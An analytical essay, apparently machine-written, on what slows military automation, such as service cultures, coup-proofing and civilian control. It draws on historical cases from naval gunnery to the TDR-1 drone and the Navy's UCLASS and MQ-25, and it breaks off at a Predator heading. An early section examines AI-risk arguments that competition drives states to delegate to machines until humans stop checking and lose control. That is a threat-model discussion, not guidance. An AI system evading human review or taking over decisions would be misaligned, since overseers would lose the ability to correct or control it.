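# Service cultures, coup-proofing and civilian control as brakes on military automation

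## What could slow a military's move to automation?

Military automation is the transfer of military tasks from people to machines, whether the machine acts alone or only advises. Examples include autopilots, software that sorts satellite images, and missiles that pick their own targets. Automation often comes with delegation, in which a commander gives a subordinate or a machine the authority to make a decision that the commander used to make.

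On the day of victory over Japan in 1945, General Henry Arnold of the US Army Air Forces told his airmen that planes "with no men in them at all" might fight the next war. Yet for seventy years the United States developed uncrewed aircraft (drones) in small cycles and never fully committed to them, as Grant (2020) recounts in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*.

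The pace has since picked up. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. According to an intelligence official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), image recognition in Maven, the department's targeting software, raised the number of targets staff could process in a day from fewer than a hundred to 1,000, and adding a large language model raised it to 5,000. Some writers on AI expect nothing to hold back this kind of change for long, because states are competing with each other.

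### The competition argument

That expectation rests on the competition argument, the claim that rivalry forces states to delegate to machines because those that refuse fall behind. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) apply it to society as a whole, with armed forces as one case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds military detail. The strongest form of the argument runs as follows.

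1. Machines come to do a task better or more cheaply than people. Kulveit and colleagues stress copying: a human expert needs years of training, while a trained AI system costs only computing power to duplicate.
2. People stop checking. Overseers review the machine's output carefully at the start, Hendrycks expects, but after months or years without a correction they drop the review to save effort.
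3. Speed makes the change hard to reverse. Each side's machines quicken the fighting until no human staff can follow it, and commanders then have to cede decisions to keep up.
4. States that hold back lose ground. Countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted", in Hendrycks's words. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".
5. Knowing the danger does not help. Hendrycks imagines a war in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI systems if they grant them more autonomy, and certain defeat if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Rational leaders may take the gamble.

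Let D be the harm of defeat and C the harm of losing control. If refusing to delegate makes defeat certain, while delegating removes the danger of defeat but carries a 10% chance of losing control, the expected harm is D from refusing and 0.1 × C from delegating. Delegating is then the better choice as long as C is less than ten times D, and leaders who regard defeat as the end of their country may well think that nothing is ten times worse. But this result depends heavily on defeat being certain. If refusing instead means a 30% chance of defeat and delegating a 10% chance, delegating reduces the expected harm of defeat by only 0.2 × D, so it is better only if losing control is less than twice as bad as losing the war. The argument for delegating, which is strong where machines decide wars, is therefore a good deal weaker where they only help.

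The argument also assumes that no domestic opposition can hold out against automation. The leaders in the example weigh the odds and act as if a state were one person. Real states act through air forces, ministries, courts and nervous presidents, all of which would have to give way. Hendrycks does allow that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could stop the process, but that would be an agreement among rival states rather than resistance inside one of them.

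Competition may put less pressure on armies to automate than on firms. An inefficient firm can go bankrupt within a few years, but great powers seldom fight one another, so an army can keep an inefficient practice for decades before suffering for it in war. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues on other grounds, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if progress is uninterrupted, an army still has to adopt the technology, and people inside the state can obstruct that.

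### Removing the pilot and removing the decision

Uncrewed weapons differ in how much a person controls them. In a remotely operated system, a person controls the weapon from a distance. Most first-person-view drones in Ukraine, which are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera feed, are remotely operated. A growing number of them trail a fibre-optic cable so that jamming cannot cut the link to the pilot.

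A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Some Ukrainian drones now have terminal guidance, which keeps the drone flying towards the target its pilot picked even if the link fails. Steckler reports that one Ukrainian firm sells its AI guidance modules for $300 per drone.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the likely first battlefield use as Libya in March 2020, when a drone hunted retreating forces. The first use is hard to confirm because an onlooker can hardly tell from a strike whether a person or a program chose the target.

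Resistance to uncrewed aircraft is different from resistance to machine decisions. A person still makes the decisions when an aircraft is operated remotely, whereas software that recommends targets takes over part of the judgement even with a pilot in the cockpit. Grant interviewed US naval officers and found both kinds of unease, with different causes. Carrier pilots earn grades and standing by landing on a deck, and an aircraft that lands itself takes that away. On machine decisions, Captain Edward McCabe, a former air wing commodore, described a consensus in the Navy that an uncrewed aircraft must keep a "man in the loop" for as long as it carries weapons.

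Much of the historical evidence is about replacing pilots in the cockpit. Grant's study covers US uncrewed aircraft from 1991 to 2015. Almost all of them sat at level 3 or below on a scale the Pentagon has used, which runs from 1 for remote guidance to 10 for fully autonomous swarms. A service that rejected these aircraft was rejecting very little machine judgement. Maven, which displaced no pilots, did spread. Pilots' resistance to uncrewed aircraft therefore does not guarantee that humans will keep the decision to kill.

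### Where brakes come from and what they do

A brake is any domestic factor that delays, narrows or prevents automation. The most familiar brakes come from the services (the main branches of the armed forces, such as the army, navy and air force). Each has a service culture, made up of the beliefs, identities and career rewards that shape what it wants to buy and do. That culture may favour the crewed ships and aircraft on which the service's leaders made their names. Officers may also fear being blamed for a machine's mistake.

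A ruler who fears a coup may distrust any system that lets a few people command a great deal of force. Such a ruler may extend coup-proofing, the measures that make it harder for the armed forces to seize power, to machines. But the same fear can also make automation attractive, because human soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while a government falls. AI systems "do not form independent power bases" as long as someone controls them, and Kulveit and colleagues count this among the reasons why states will want them.

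The remaining brakes come from civilian control, which includes both political leaders' authority over the armed forces and the institutions that enforce it. Directives, legal checks, weapons tests and budget votes all take time, and any of them can end in a refusal. These brakes too can have the opposite effect, since a test that delays a system by months may speed its adoption later. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants to reduce many barriers to military AI but argues against gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity because trust will determine how widely soldiers use these systems.

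Brakes on automation differ in their effects as well as their sources, and some only delay adoption. Ukraine's top leaders at first resisted first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overrode the leaders' doubts.

Other brakes divert a machine to lesser uses, as happened in US Army aviation. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that treated uncrewed aircraft as combat power in their own right teamed them with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander put mission success at up to 95% for the teams, compared with 80% for aircraft operating alone. From 2014 until 2025, however, the Army attached Shadow drones to Apache units mainly to extend what the helicopter pilots could see. Major General Michael Lundy, who then ran the Army's aviation centre, rejected a larger uncrewed fleet in 2016: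 "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

Only prevention directly contradicts the argument that competition will eventually force militaries to automate. A delay is consistent with that argument, but it may matter just as much as prevention if it lasts until a war ends or rivals agree on limits. Diversion is the easiest to overlook because the state owns the machines and appears to have automated.

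### Four theories of military innovation

Since the 1980s, political scientists have debated when armed forces change the way they fight. Grant reviews this debate, and four positions in it bear directly on what would remove a brake on automation.

Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that civilians force militaries to change. A service left alone adjusts little beyond its tactics. When rivals grow more dangerous, political leaders choose an offensive or defensive strategy and direct the services to change their doctrine and weapons to fit. On this theory, resistance to automation should last only while the outside threat is mild, which makes it the theory most favorable to the competition argument. Its weakness, as Deborah Avant pointed out, is that civilians must be paying attention and have the time and inclination to intervene. Kimberly Zisk, who studied the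 Soviet armed forces, found that officers also watch foreign armies and make changes on their own initiative.

Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave civilians a smaller role and focused on careers. He defined a major innovation as one that changes how one of a service's main combat arms fights or creates a new arm. Such innovations take hold when officers can win promotion by working on them, and promising inventions stall where a service does not move people into the new work. Money matters less, since Rosen found that plentiful resources neither blocked innovation nor guaranteed it. By this reasoning, promotions are a better guide to change than budgets, because a service that buys thousands of uncrewed aircraft but never promotes any of their operators to general has not changed very much.

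Elizabeth Kier compared France and Britain between the world wars in *Imagining War* (1997) and concluded that a foreign threat leaves a military with more than one possible doctrine. Officers judge the options by the assumptions of their organisation's culture, and domestic politics narrows them further. Two services with the same money, technology and enemy can therefore want different machines. Critics reply that Kier overstates the role of culture and that her theory does not generalise well. The explanation also becomes circular if an analyst infers a service's culture from the weapons it rejected and then uses that culture to explain the rejections.

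Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption depends on capacity, so an innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an organisation must change to use it. An army may therefore be slow to automate even without any resistance, because it may badly want autonomous aircraft and still lack the training, supply chains and doctrine to use them. Grant objects that this is close to a tautology, that organisations change if and only if they can. Even so, any claim that service culture, coup-proofing or civilian control slows automation has to explain the delay better than a lack of capacity does.

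### Telling resistance from reasoned rejection

Armed forces reject many machines for good reasons, so a late or cancelled weapon is evidence of a brake on automation only if the state could afford it, it worked, and the forces needed it. Grant began by asking why the US services did not own the most capable uncrewed aircraft despite ample money, mature technology and an operational need. After tracing ten Air Force and Navy programmes, he concluded that these conditions often did not hold. He found that adoption depended mainly on a capability gap, mature technology and steady funding, while culture strengthened or weakened the result.

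DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance aircraft of the 1990s, illustrates the test. Its shape was unstable and highly experimental, its software was over-ambitious, and no threat of the time made it necessary. Its cancellation is therefore weak evidence of resistance from pilots. UCLASS, a carrier aircraft that the Navy abandoned, is harder to judge because it had a better claim to meet a need.

A weapon is affordable only if funding is steady over many years, which one generous budget does not provide. It has "worked" only if the whole system worked. The Predator, a remotely operated aircraft that the Air Force did adopt, came with weak provision for bad weather, maintenance, supply and training. Need is the hardest condition to judge, because the service that stands to lose by a change usually has a large say in deciding what is needed. If culture shapes what officers recognise as a need,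 a finding that no requirement exists can itself reflect a cultural brake. When a weapon fails the test, other reasons are enough to explain the outcome, but a brake may still have been present. When a weapon passes and still stays out of service, that suggests a brake, but further evidence is needed to show which one.

Adoption is also a matter of degree. Grant calls it strong when a service remakes a core part of itself around the new machine, as the US Navy did with the aircraft carrier. Adoption is weak when the service uses the machine but leaves its core mission and identity alone, as the Air Force did with intercontinental missiles. Weak adoption of a machine that is affordable, effective and needed is a sign of diversion.

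Army aviation's record is mixed on this test. Units that deployed without their Shadow drones had a sound reason, since the Shadow was ageing and, as one company commander explained, they had more reliable and more lethal aircraft in the field. The decision to treat uncrewed aircraft as helpers for helicopters is harder to defend on those grounds, because the Army had already seen in Iraq what they could do in a larger role.

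## Did armed forces' resistance delay earlier weapons?

Officers resisted new weapons long before drones existed, and the older cases are useful because historians know how they ended. Measuring a delay requires knowing the year a weapon worked and the year a service seriously adopted it. Both years are hard to determine, since a weapon may work on one ship years before it is fit for a whole fleet.

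### Naval gunnery

One of the best-known cases is continuous-aim fire, a better way of aiming existing naval guns. Before 1898 a naval gunner set his gun for range, waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Good gunners were rare, and Morison (1950), a historian who had written a biography of one of the reformers, compares them to artists. In 1898 Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy changed the gearing on his guns so that a gunner could keep the barrel on the target throughout the roll, a technique most sailors could learn. He also remounted the telescopic sight so that the recoil no longer drove it into the gunner's eye.

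Naval gunnery became far more accurate within six years. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at a hulk 1,600 yards away and scored two hits in total. Six years later a single gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target fifteen times in one minute at the same range.

Lieutenant William Sims of the US Navy learned the method from Scott in 1900 and sent Washington 13 reports on it over two years. The Navy's bureaus filed the early ones without replying. Sims then sent copies to other officers, which forced an answer. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that American equipment was as good as British, and that continuous aim was impossible because five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to counter a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the bureau had run its test on dry land. At sea, the gun's inertia does much to hold it steady as the ship rolls. Sims finally wrote to President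 Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 and made him inspector of target practice.

Morison explains the resistance by describing a navy as a society organised around its weapons, whose members rightly sense that a new weapon will change their place in it. Gunnery officers, who had counted for little, became some of the most important men aboard after 1903, and promotions followed. The resistance, however, came from the officers who had designed the equipment Sims was criticising, not from the gunners whose rare skill had lost its value. Those officers had also just won the Spanish-American War with that equipment, although only 121 of the 9,500 shots the Navy fired had hit anything.

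The delay lasted about two years if counted from Sims's first report, or four if counted from Scott's first success. It did not harm the United States in battle, because the Navy fought no enemy fleet in those years.

### Machine guns, rifles and horses

The British army took three decades to adopt the machine gun in large numbers. Hiram Maxim demonstrated his automatic gun in 1884, and British forces were using it in African colonial wars within a decade. Yet a British battalion of about 1,000 men went to war in 1914 with only two machine guns. John Ellis, in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), attributes this to officers' belief that courage and the charge decided battles between Europeans. They changed their minds during the First World War. The army formed a Machine Gun Corps in October 1915, and David Lloyd George, the civilian minister of munitions, ordered far more guns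 than the generals had requested.

Culture was probably only part of the reason the British army was slow to adopt machine guns. Its School of Musketry asked for six per battalion in 1909, and the War Office refused, largely because of the cost. Germany entered the war with roughly the same number per battalion, though it grouped them in companies and used them better. The guns were also heavy and hard to move forward with attacking infantry. The harm done by the delay is difficult to separate from the wider slaughter of 1914 and 1915, when every army sent infantry into fire that its commanders had underestimated.

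Lack of money alone can delay a weapon's adoption as harmfully as cultural resistance can. In 1851 Austria rejected the Dreyse needle gun, a breech-loading rifle that fired three times as fast as Austria's muzzle-loaders. Abatti (2005), in *Small Power*, attributes the decision entirely to the budget. Prussia adopted the rifle, and its infantry used it to defeat Austria in 1866.

The horse cavalry became the standard example of military nostalgia after Edward Katzenbach published an article on it in 1958. Tanks first fought in 1916, but the US Army still had horse regiments when France fell in 1940. Cavalrymen thought the tank "deaf and blind", according to the U.S. Army's *From Horses to Tanks*. The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation, a group sympathetic to the horse, says that Major General John Herr, the last chief of cavalry, defended the horse so stubbornly that he and the Army's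 chief of staff, George Marshall, ended up barely speaking. The Army created an Armored Force in July 1940, and Marshall abolished Herr's post in 1942.

The cavalrymen had better reasons for keeping their horses than is usually claimed. Katzenbach himself pointed out that American cavalry were really mounted infantry, who rode to the battle and fought on foot. The tanks of 1916 moved at walking pace and broke down constantly, so keeping horses was still sensible in 1920. Fast tanks arrived only around 1930. Congress had also slowed the change with a 1920 law that assigned tanks to the infantry, and the cavalry had to call its own tanks "combat cars". A fair estimate of the delay is therefore about ten years rather than 24.

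Resistance to replacing horses did the United States little harm, since the Army had nearly finished replacing them before it fought the Germans. The new mechanized cavalry suffered from the opposite mistake, a doctrine that limited it to reconnaissance. In North Africa it had to do all the old jobs of horse cavalry, for which nobody had prepared it.

### Aircraft carriers and long-range missiles

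The US Navy took to aircraft quickly, though at first in a supporting role, despite a 1920s joke, repeated by Morison, that naval officers preferred battleships to aircraft carriers because they made more comfortable homes. In February 1919 the battleship *Texas* fired at long range while an aircraft reported by radio where the shells fell. Weapons and Warfare's *Implications of the System* reports that one officer estimated this made the guns up to 200 percent more effective, and that the Navy embraced the practice.

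Career prospects were probably one reason naval aircraft moved beyond a supporting role, unlike the Army's later Shadow drones. The Navy set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and from 1926 the law required carrier captains to be aviators, so flying became a route to senior command. This fits Rosen's theory about promotions.

The carrier's doubters were also right for a long time. Carrier aircraft of the 1920s carried small bombs over short distances, and December 1941 was the first time aircraft sank a battleship that was under way and fighting back. By then the United States had seven large carriers. Resistance from battleship officers may have delayed the Navy's adoption of the carrier as its main weapon by five years, but hardly more.

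The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) threatened bomber pilots in much the same way. The US Air Force cancelled its first ICBM project in 1947, made the missile a high priority only in March 1954, and had its first missiles ready to fire in 1959. Beard (1976), in *Developing the ICBM*, argued that the service could have had the missile sooner if its leaders had been less attached to bombers. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* lists other causes of the delay, including scarce money and quarrels between agencies.

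The Air Force was slow to build long-range missiles, yet it fought hard to control them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it responsibility for them in March 1950, over the Army's opposition. In 1951 an Army officer left behind a memo after a meeting, predicting that an Air Force without missiles would shrink to "another Transportation Corps in 15 or 20 years". A service that claims a weapon to keep it from a rival can delay it more than a service that ignores it, because no one else is then allowed to speed up its development.

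How much of the delay resistance caused depends on when the missile became practical. In 1947 an atomic bomb weighed about five tons, and no guidance system could land one close enough to a target on another continent. Hydrogen bombs removed both problems, since they were expected to be lighter and so powerful that a near miss would be enough. A scientific committee under John von Neumann made this case in early 1954, and Trevor Gardner, a civilian Air Force official, used it to push the missile through. According to an early account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, building the missile took very little new research, which supports Beard, but the account describes the programme after 1954.

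The delay was therefore between one and seven years. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile first, in August 1957, which caused great alarm in the United States, but the Americans soon had more of these missiles.

### The TDR-1 assault drone

The closest precedent for today's uncrewed weapons is the TDR-1, a cheap wooden aircraft with a television camera in its nose. It usually carried a 2,000-pound bomb, and a crew in a following aircraft watched the picture and steered it into its target.

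The US Navy began work on radio-controlled aircraft in 1917 but let it lapse around 1925. It revived the work in 1936 because its gunners needed realistic targets, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963). In August 1938 the well-trained gunners of the carrier *Ranger* fired at a drone on two passes and missed both times. Target drones became routine soon afterwards, even though they embarrassed the gunners.

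The Navy had more doubts about using the same drone as a weapon. Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer, proposed a guided missile to the Navy in 1934 and again in 1937. The Navy turned him down but changed its mind in 1940 as war approached. By August 1941 operators using television had flown about fifty simulated torpedo attacks, all but three of which were satisfactory. Further tests in April 1942 went well enough that Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, ordered the drone into combat as soon as possible.

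The planned number of drones then rose from 200 to 1,000 in May 1942, fell to 500 that summer, rose to 3,000 in March 1943, dropped to 2,000 within weeks and ended at 388 in March 1944. Most of the opposition came from the Bureau of Aeronautics. *Navy Assault Drones (1936-1944)* (2018) describes the bureau as stalling, and Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944* blames military politics and a dislike of outside ideas.

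The bureau's objections were serious, though. Its head, Admiral John Towers, had pressed for tests of an attack drone in 1941. His staff calculated that the full plan would need 10,000 people, including 1,300 aviators, and about $235 million. At the time, pilot training was behind schedule and aircraft factories had more work than they could handle. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, later refused to spare carriers or airfields for an unproven weapon while the United States was winning the war with ordinary ones.

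One unit did take the drone into combat, in the Solomon Islands in September and October 1944. It used 46 drones and scored 18 hits, according to *Interstate BQ-4/TDR* (Parsch, 2003). Fifteen never reached their targets and no Americans died in the attacks, according to Air & Space magazine. Pacific Wrecks reports that some bombs failed to explode and that interference with the controls brought down two of the four drones in a raid near Rabaul. The Navy had cancelled the programme shortly before these missions.

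The drone failed the test of affordability, performance and need at every stage, for a different reason each time. In early 1942 the Navy badly needed new weapons, but the drone was not ready. By 1944 the drone more or less worked, but the Navy no longer needed it, so the cancellation was reasonable when it came.

But earlier reluctance had helped to make Nimitz's refusal of the drone reasonable. Towers had insisted that it use no engines or materials from the regular aircraft industry, which left it with a top speed of about 140 miles per hour, and this slowness was one of Nimitz's reasons. In their preface to Spark's *Command Break* (2005), two retired naval officers also blame the programme's own managers, whose poor scheduling left trained pilots waiting for aircraft.

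The resistance probably did little harm in that war and more afterwards. Howeth believed that the United States would have led the world in guided missiles by a wide margin if senior officers had taken an interest in the experiments of the 1920s.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Japan is the famous example of a society that rejected a weapon outright. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan mastered firearms in the sixteenth century and then abandoned them for more than two hundred years. His main reason, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), was that the samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword, bow and spear, and hated the peasants who could threaten them after brief training with a matchlock. The government then made gunmaking a state monopoly and allowed very little production.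 If Perrin were right, a warrior class would have suppressed the best weapon of its age for centuries.

Japanese historians reject this account, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). Guns were common throughout the period. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers held more than 1,000 guns, while warriors held 200. In one group of mountain villages, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the villages had 586 guns by 1836. Most villagers used them to hunt or to protect crops from animals. The samurai did not scorn guns either, and gunnery schools taught them marksmanship as a martial art.

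People in Japan largely stopped shooting at each other. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and villagers who rose in protest used their guns to send signals. Perrin was right that the state controlled gunmaking and that output fell, but the simplest explanation is peace, since Japan had almost no wars to fight after 1638. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, quotes the historian Conrad Totman's review of Perrin: "Guns went out of style because war ended". When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's lords hurried to buy modern weapons.

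Japan is therefore poor evidence that a warrior culture can resist military competition, because it faced hardly any. It is better evidence that people can own a weapon for generations and agree not to use it on each other. That restraint lasted while both sides gained from it and no foreign enemy threatened either.

### How long the delays lasted

The starting dates below are judgements about when each weapon became good enough to be worth adopting. A harsher critic of the officers would choose earlier dates.

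| Weapon and force | Good enough by | Adopted in earnest | Delay in years | Main obstacles | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-aim gunfire, US Navy | 1900 | 1902 | 2 | Officers defending their own equipment | President Roosevelt, after Sims's appeal |
| Breech-loading rifle, Austria | 1851 | After 1866 | 15 or more | Money | Defeat in war |
| Machine gun, British Army | About 1890 | 1915 | About 25 | Faith in the charge, money, weight | War and a civilian minister |
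| Tanks in place of horses, US Army | About 1930 | 1940 | About 10 | Cavalry officers, the law of 1920, money | War in Europe and Marshall |
| Carrier as main weapon, US Navy | 1936 or later | 1941 | Up to 5 | Battleship officers, weak aircraft | War, after reform by naval aviators |
| Intercontinental missile, US Air Force | 1947 to 1953 | 1954 | 1 to 7 | Bomber officers, heavy warheads, money | Lighter warheads and civilian officials |
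| TDR-1 assault drone, US Navy | 1942 to 1944 | Never | No adoption | Strained industry, slow aircraft, doubtful admirals | The Navy cancelled it |

Officers' resistance delayed most of these weapons, but in nearly every case tight budgets or faults in the weapon also contributed. The longest delays ended only with a war. In peacetime, civilians ended the delay in naval gunnery and helped to end it for the missile. Morison agreed with the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan that no service can reform itself without outside help, but the outsiders also needed help from within the service, as Roosevelt would not have known what to change without Sims. The TDR-1 shows that even strong support within the service may not be enough, since it had a determined champion in Captain Oscar Smith and, for a time, the backing of the Navy's highest officers.

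Delays of two to ten years did limited harm when a rifle or a battleship stayed useful for decades. The same delays today would span several generations of AI software, so resistance no stronger than in the past could now leave a force much further behind the best available technology.

### When the sceptics were right

Histories of innovation mostly feature officers who were wrong to resist a new weapon. Suppose a navy rejects 50 proposals in a generation, and 45 of them would have failed. Later writers will concentrate on the other five, because those weapons went on to change warfare. These histories therefore cannot show how often resistance is mistaken. That would require a list of everything the services rejected, and nobody has compiled one.

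Officers who doubted a new weapon were sometimes right, as they were about the US Navy's airships *Akron* and *Macon*. The Navy built these two giant airships in the early 1930s, and they launched and recovered small fighter planes in flight. Both crashed within a few years, and *In Search of a Good Host* (Padgett 2020) concludes that they failed as a platform.

A more relevant case is the barrier of electronic sensors and mines that Robert McNamara, the civilian defense secretary, approved in 1966 to detect and stop troops entering South Vietnam from the north. Marine commanders objected that building and guarding it would tie down men they needed elsewhere. As with naval gunnery, an outsider forced an idea on a reluctant service, but this time the idea was bad. Schneider and Macdonald, in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, call the sensor fence a failed experiment in uncrewed warfare. They add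 that three decades of technical progress later made a similar approach workable, so the Marines were right about the sensors available at the time.

It would also be hard to identify a good weapon that a service had blocked outright. If no other country built it, nobody would learn that it was good, and blocking it would look like the sensible rejection of a bad idea. The absence of clear examples is therefore only weak evidence that services never prevent good weapons from being built.

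The nearest thing to a suspicious case before 1990 is the Lightning Bug, an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that the US Air Force launched from transport planes over Vietnam. Padgett judges the aircraft a success, and one of them, nicknamed Tom Cat, flew 68 missions. But the Air Force gave up its Lightning Bugs within a few years of the war. The decision looks suspicious because pilots ran the Air Force, though money was also short and the need had shrunk, which may be enough to explain it.

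## Have pilots kept uncrewed combat aircraft out?

Pilots ran the US Air Force when it gave up the Lightning Bug, and they have had a large say in most American decisions on uncrewed combat aircraft since. If they were determined to protect their jobs, the decisions of the past 25 years should show it. Critics of pilots most often cite the Navy's carrier drone.

### From carrier striker to tanker

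The Navy's attempt grew out of the X-45, an experimental uncrewed jet that Boeing developed from 1999 for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two X-45As flew in coordination, then detected and engaged simulated anti-aircraft missile sites. Boeing designed a successor to carry about as many weapons as an F-35 fighter to targets about 1,500 miles away, while Northrop Grumman built a naval counterpart, the X-47A. The Pentagon merged the two projects in 2003, cut more than $1 billion from the joint programme the next year and split it up again in 2006 (Turner and Wickert, *Innovation Lost*, 2016). The Air Force left to pursue a long-range bomber.

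*Winged Luddites* (Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, 2022) calls the split "technological infanticide". It quotes a Boeing employee who said the X-45 was expected to be "too good in key areas" and to disrupt sales of crewed fighters. Boeing had lost the work, so its employees are not neutral witnesses.

The Navy carried on alone. In August 2007 it gave Northrop Grumman $635.8 million to build two X-47Bs, tailless jets the size of a fighter, to test whether such an aircraft could operate from a carrier. On 10 July 2013 an X-47B landed itself on the carrier *George H.W. Bush*, catching the arresting wire that stops aircraft on the deck. It landed again that day, then broke off a third approach because of a computer fault and flew to an airfield ashore. In all seven carrier landings it completed that year, the X-47B caught the third of the four wires, the one naval pilots aim for, and touched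 down within about three inches of the target, according to Aerospace America's *Was it wise or foolish for U.S. Navy to choose a refueling...*. The landings were so uniform that they dented the deck. In April 2015 the X-47B also refuelled in flight.

The X-47B was only a demonstrator, and the aircraft meant for service was the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS). In June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers that approves what the services ask industry to build, endorsed a version that could enter defended airspace and strike targets there. In December 2012 the council let the Navy cut the weapons load from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000 and confine the aircraft to undefended airspace.

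The Navy's main reason was cost. It had set a ceiling of $150 million for enough aircraft to keep one in the air around the clock. Turner and Wickert estimate that this would take two aircraft, which left $75 million for each. The original UCLASS had to be about as hard to detect on radar as an F-35, which cost about $100 million at the time.

The Navy also wanted the aircraft to fly for 14 hours without refuelling, because a carrier normally works its flight deck for only 12 hours a day. Robert Martinage, a former Navy undersecretary, told Congress that this requirement forced designers to sacrifice survivability and weapons. The Navy promised to add those features later, but several experts replied that this is impossible once the airframe's shape is fixed. As with the TDR-1 and its weak engines, the specification made UCLASS less useful in combat.

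Congress wanted the original aircraft. Representative Randy Forbes, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, and Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, pressed for a stealthy strike aircraft, and McCain wanted it to carry about 4,000 pounds of weapons. For 2016, Congress gave UCLASS more than double the money the Navy had requested and directed the Navy to build an aircraft for defended airspace. It also kept paying for X-47B work that the Navy did not want.

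The defense secretary's office settled the matter in February 2016 with a budget that replaced UCLASS with an uncrewed tanker, now called the MQ-25. The budget also bought more Super Hornets, the Navy's main carrier fighter, and sped up purchases of the F-35.

### Did UCLASS deserve to survive?

UCLASS met a need for carrier aircraft with longer range. China's DF-21D missile can reach a carrier about 1,150 miles away. Without refuelling, a Super Hornet can fight only about 580 miles from its ship, and the carrier version of the F-35 about 690. An X-47B could fly about 2,400 miles, enough to strike a target roughly 1,200 miles away and return.

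It is less clear whether the technology was ready. The X-47B had taken off, landed and refuelled, but it had never dropped a bomb or found a target that was trying to hide. A Pentagon specialist told Aerospace America that the aircraft's flight systems were ten years old and that strike missions would require extensive advances in autonomy. The specialist added that the Navy could not have met all its requirements with the time and money it had.

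The Pentagon found money for crewed fighters in the same budget, so UCLASS was unaffordable partly because the Navy wanted other aircraft more. The tanker was also only about $1 billion cheaper to develop, with more than $2 billion planned for it and more than $3 billion for UCLASS.

Turner and Wickert, who wrote their paper at the National Defense University, reach their conclusion by elimination. They argue that new weapons fail because the technology does not work, nobody funds the step from experiment to production, or the organisation resists. They consider the X-47B's success and Congress's support enough to rule out the first two, which leaves resistance. But a successful demonstrator does not prove that a combat aircraft would work at the required price, and even Forbes conceded after the decision that "current cost constraints" prevented the investment for now. Their evidence shows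 that the Navy repeatedly chose the less ambitious option, but not that it did so mainly to protect pilots.

### What the Navy is buying in 2026

The MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, should suit naval pilots very well because it will take over the chore of refuelling other aircraft, which now occupies part of the Super Hornets' time. It will deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel about 575 miles from the ship. If pilots' resistance were the main cause of delay for uncrewed aircraft, the MQ-25 should have arrived quickly.

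The MQ-25 is years late. In 2016 the Navy planned to have the tankers in service by 2023 or 2024. It signed the first production contract only in September 2026, paying $562 million for three aircraft and early parts for three more. The first deliveries are expected in 2029, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). The aircraft still has to pass its precision-landing and carrier-airspace trials, according to Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. It is hard to blame pilots for a delay of five years or more to an aircraft that helps them. The delay suggests that a stealthy UCLASS would have been late too, even with the Navy's full support.

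Also in September 2026, the Navy chose Boeing to build the F/A-XX, the crewed stealth fighter that will replace the Super Hornet. The Pentagon had earlier tried to freeze the programme (Trevithick, 2026, *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract (Updated)*). The Navy persisted with the fighter, whereas it had readily given up UCLASS.

An uncrewed strike aircraft for carriers is still a long way off. In September 2025 the Navy had four companies drawing up concepts for armed drones that would accompany its fighters. Boeing has shown scale models of its MQ-25 tanker carrying anti-ship missiles, and Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that the programme is considering wider roles for the aircraft.

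Naval pilots have not objected to automation as such. Since 2016 the Navy has been giving Super Hornets software that does much of the work of a carrier landing. The software leaves pilots in the cockpit, and they have generally welcomed it, even though it takes over a skill in which they once took great pride.

### The Predator and the Air Force

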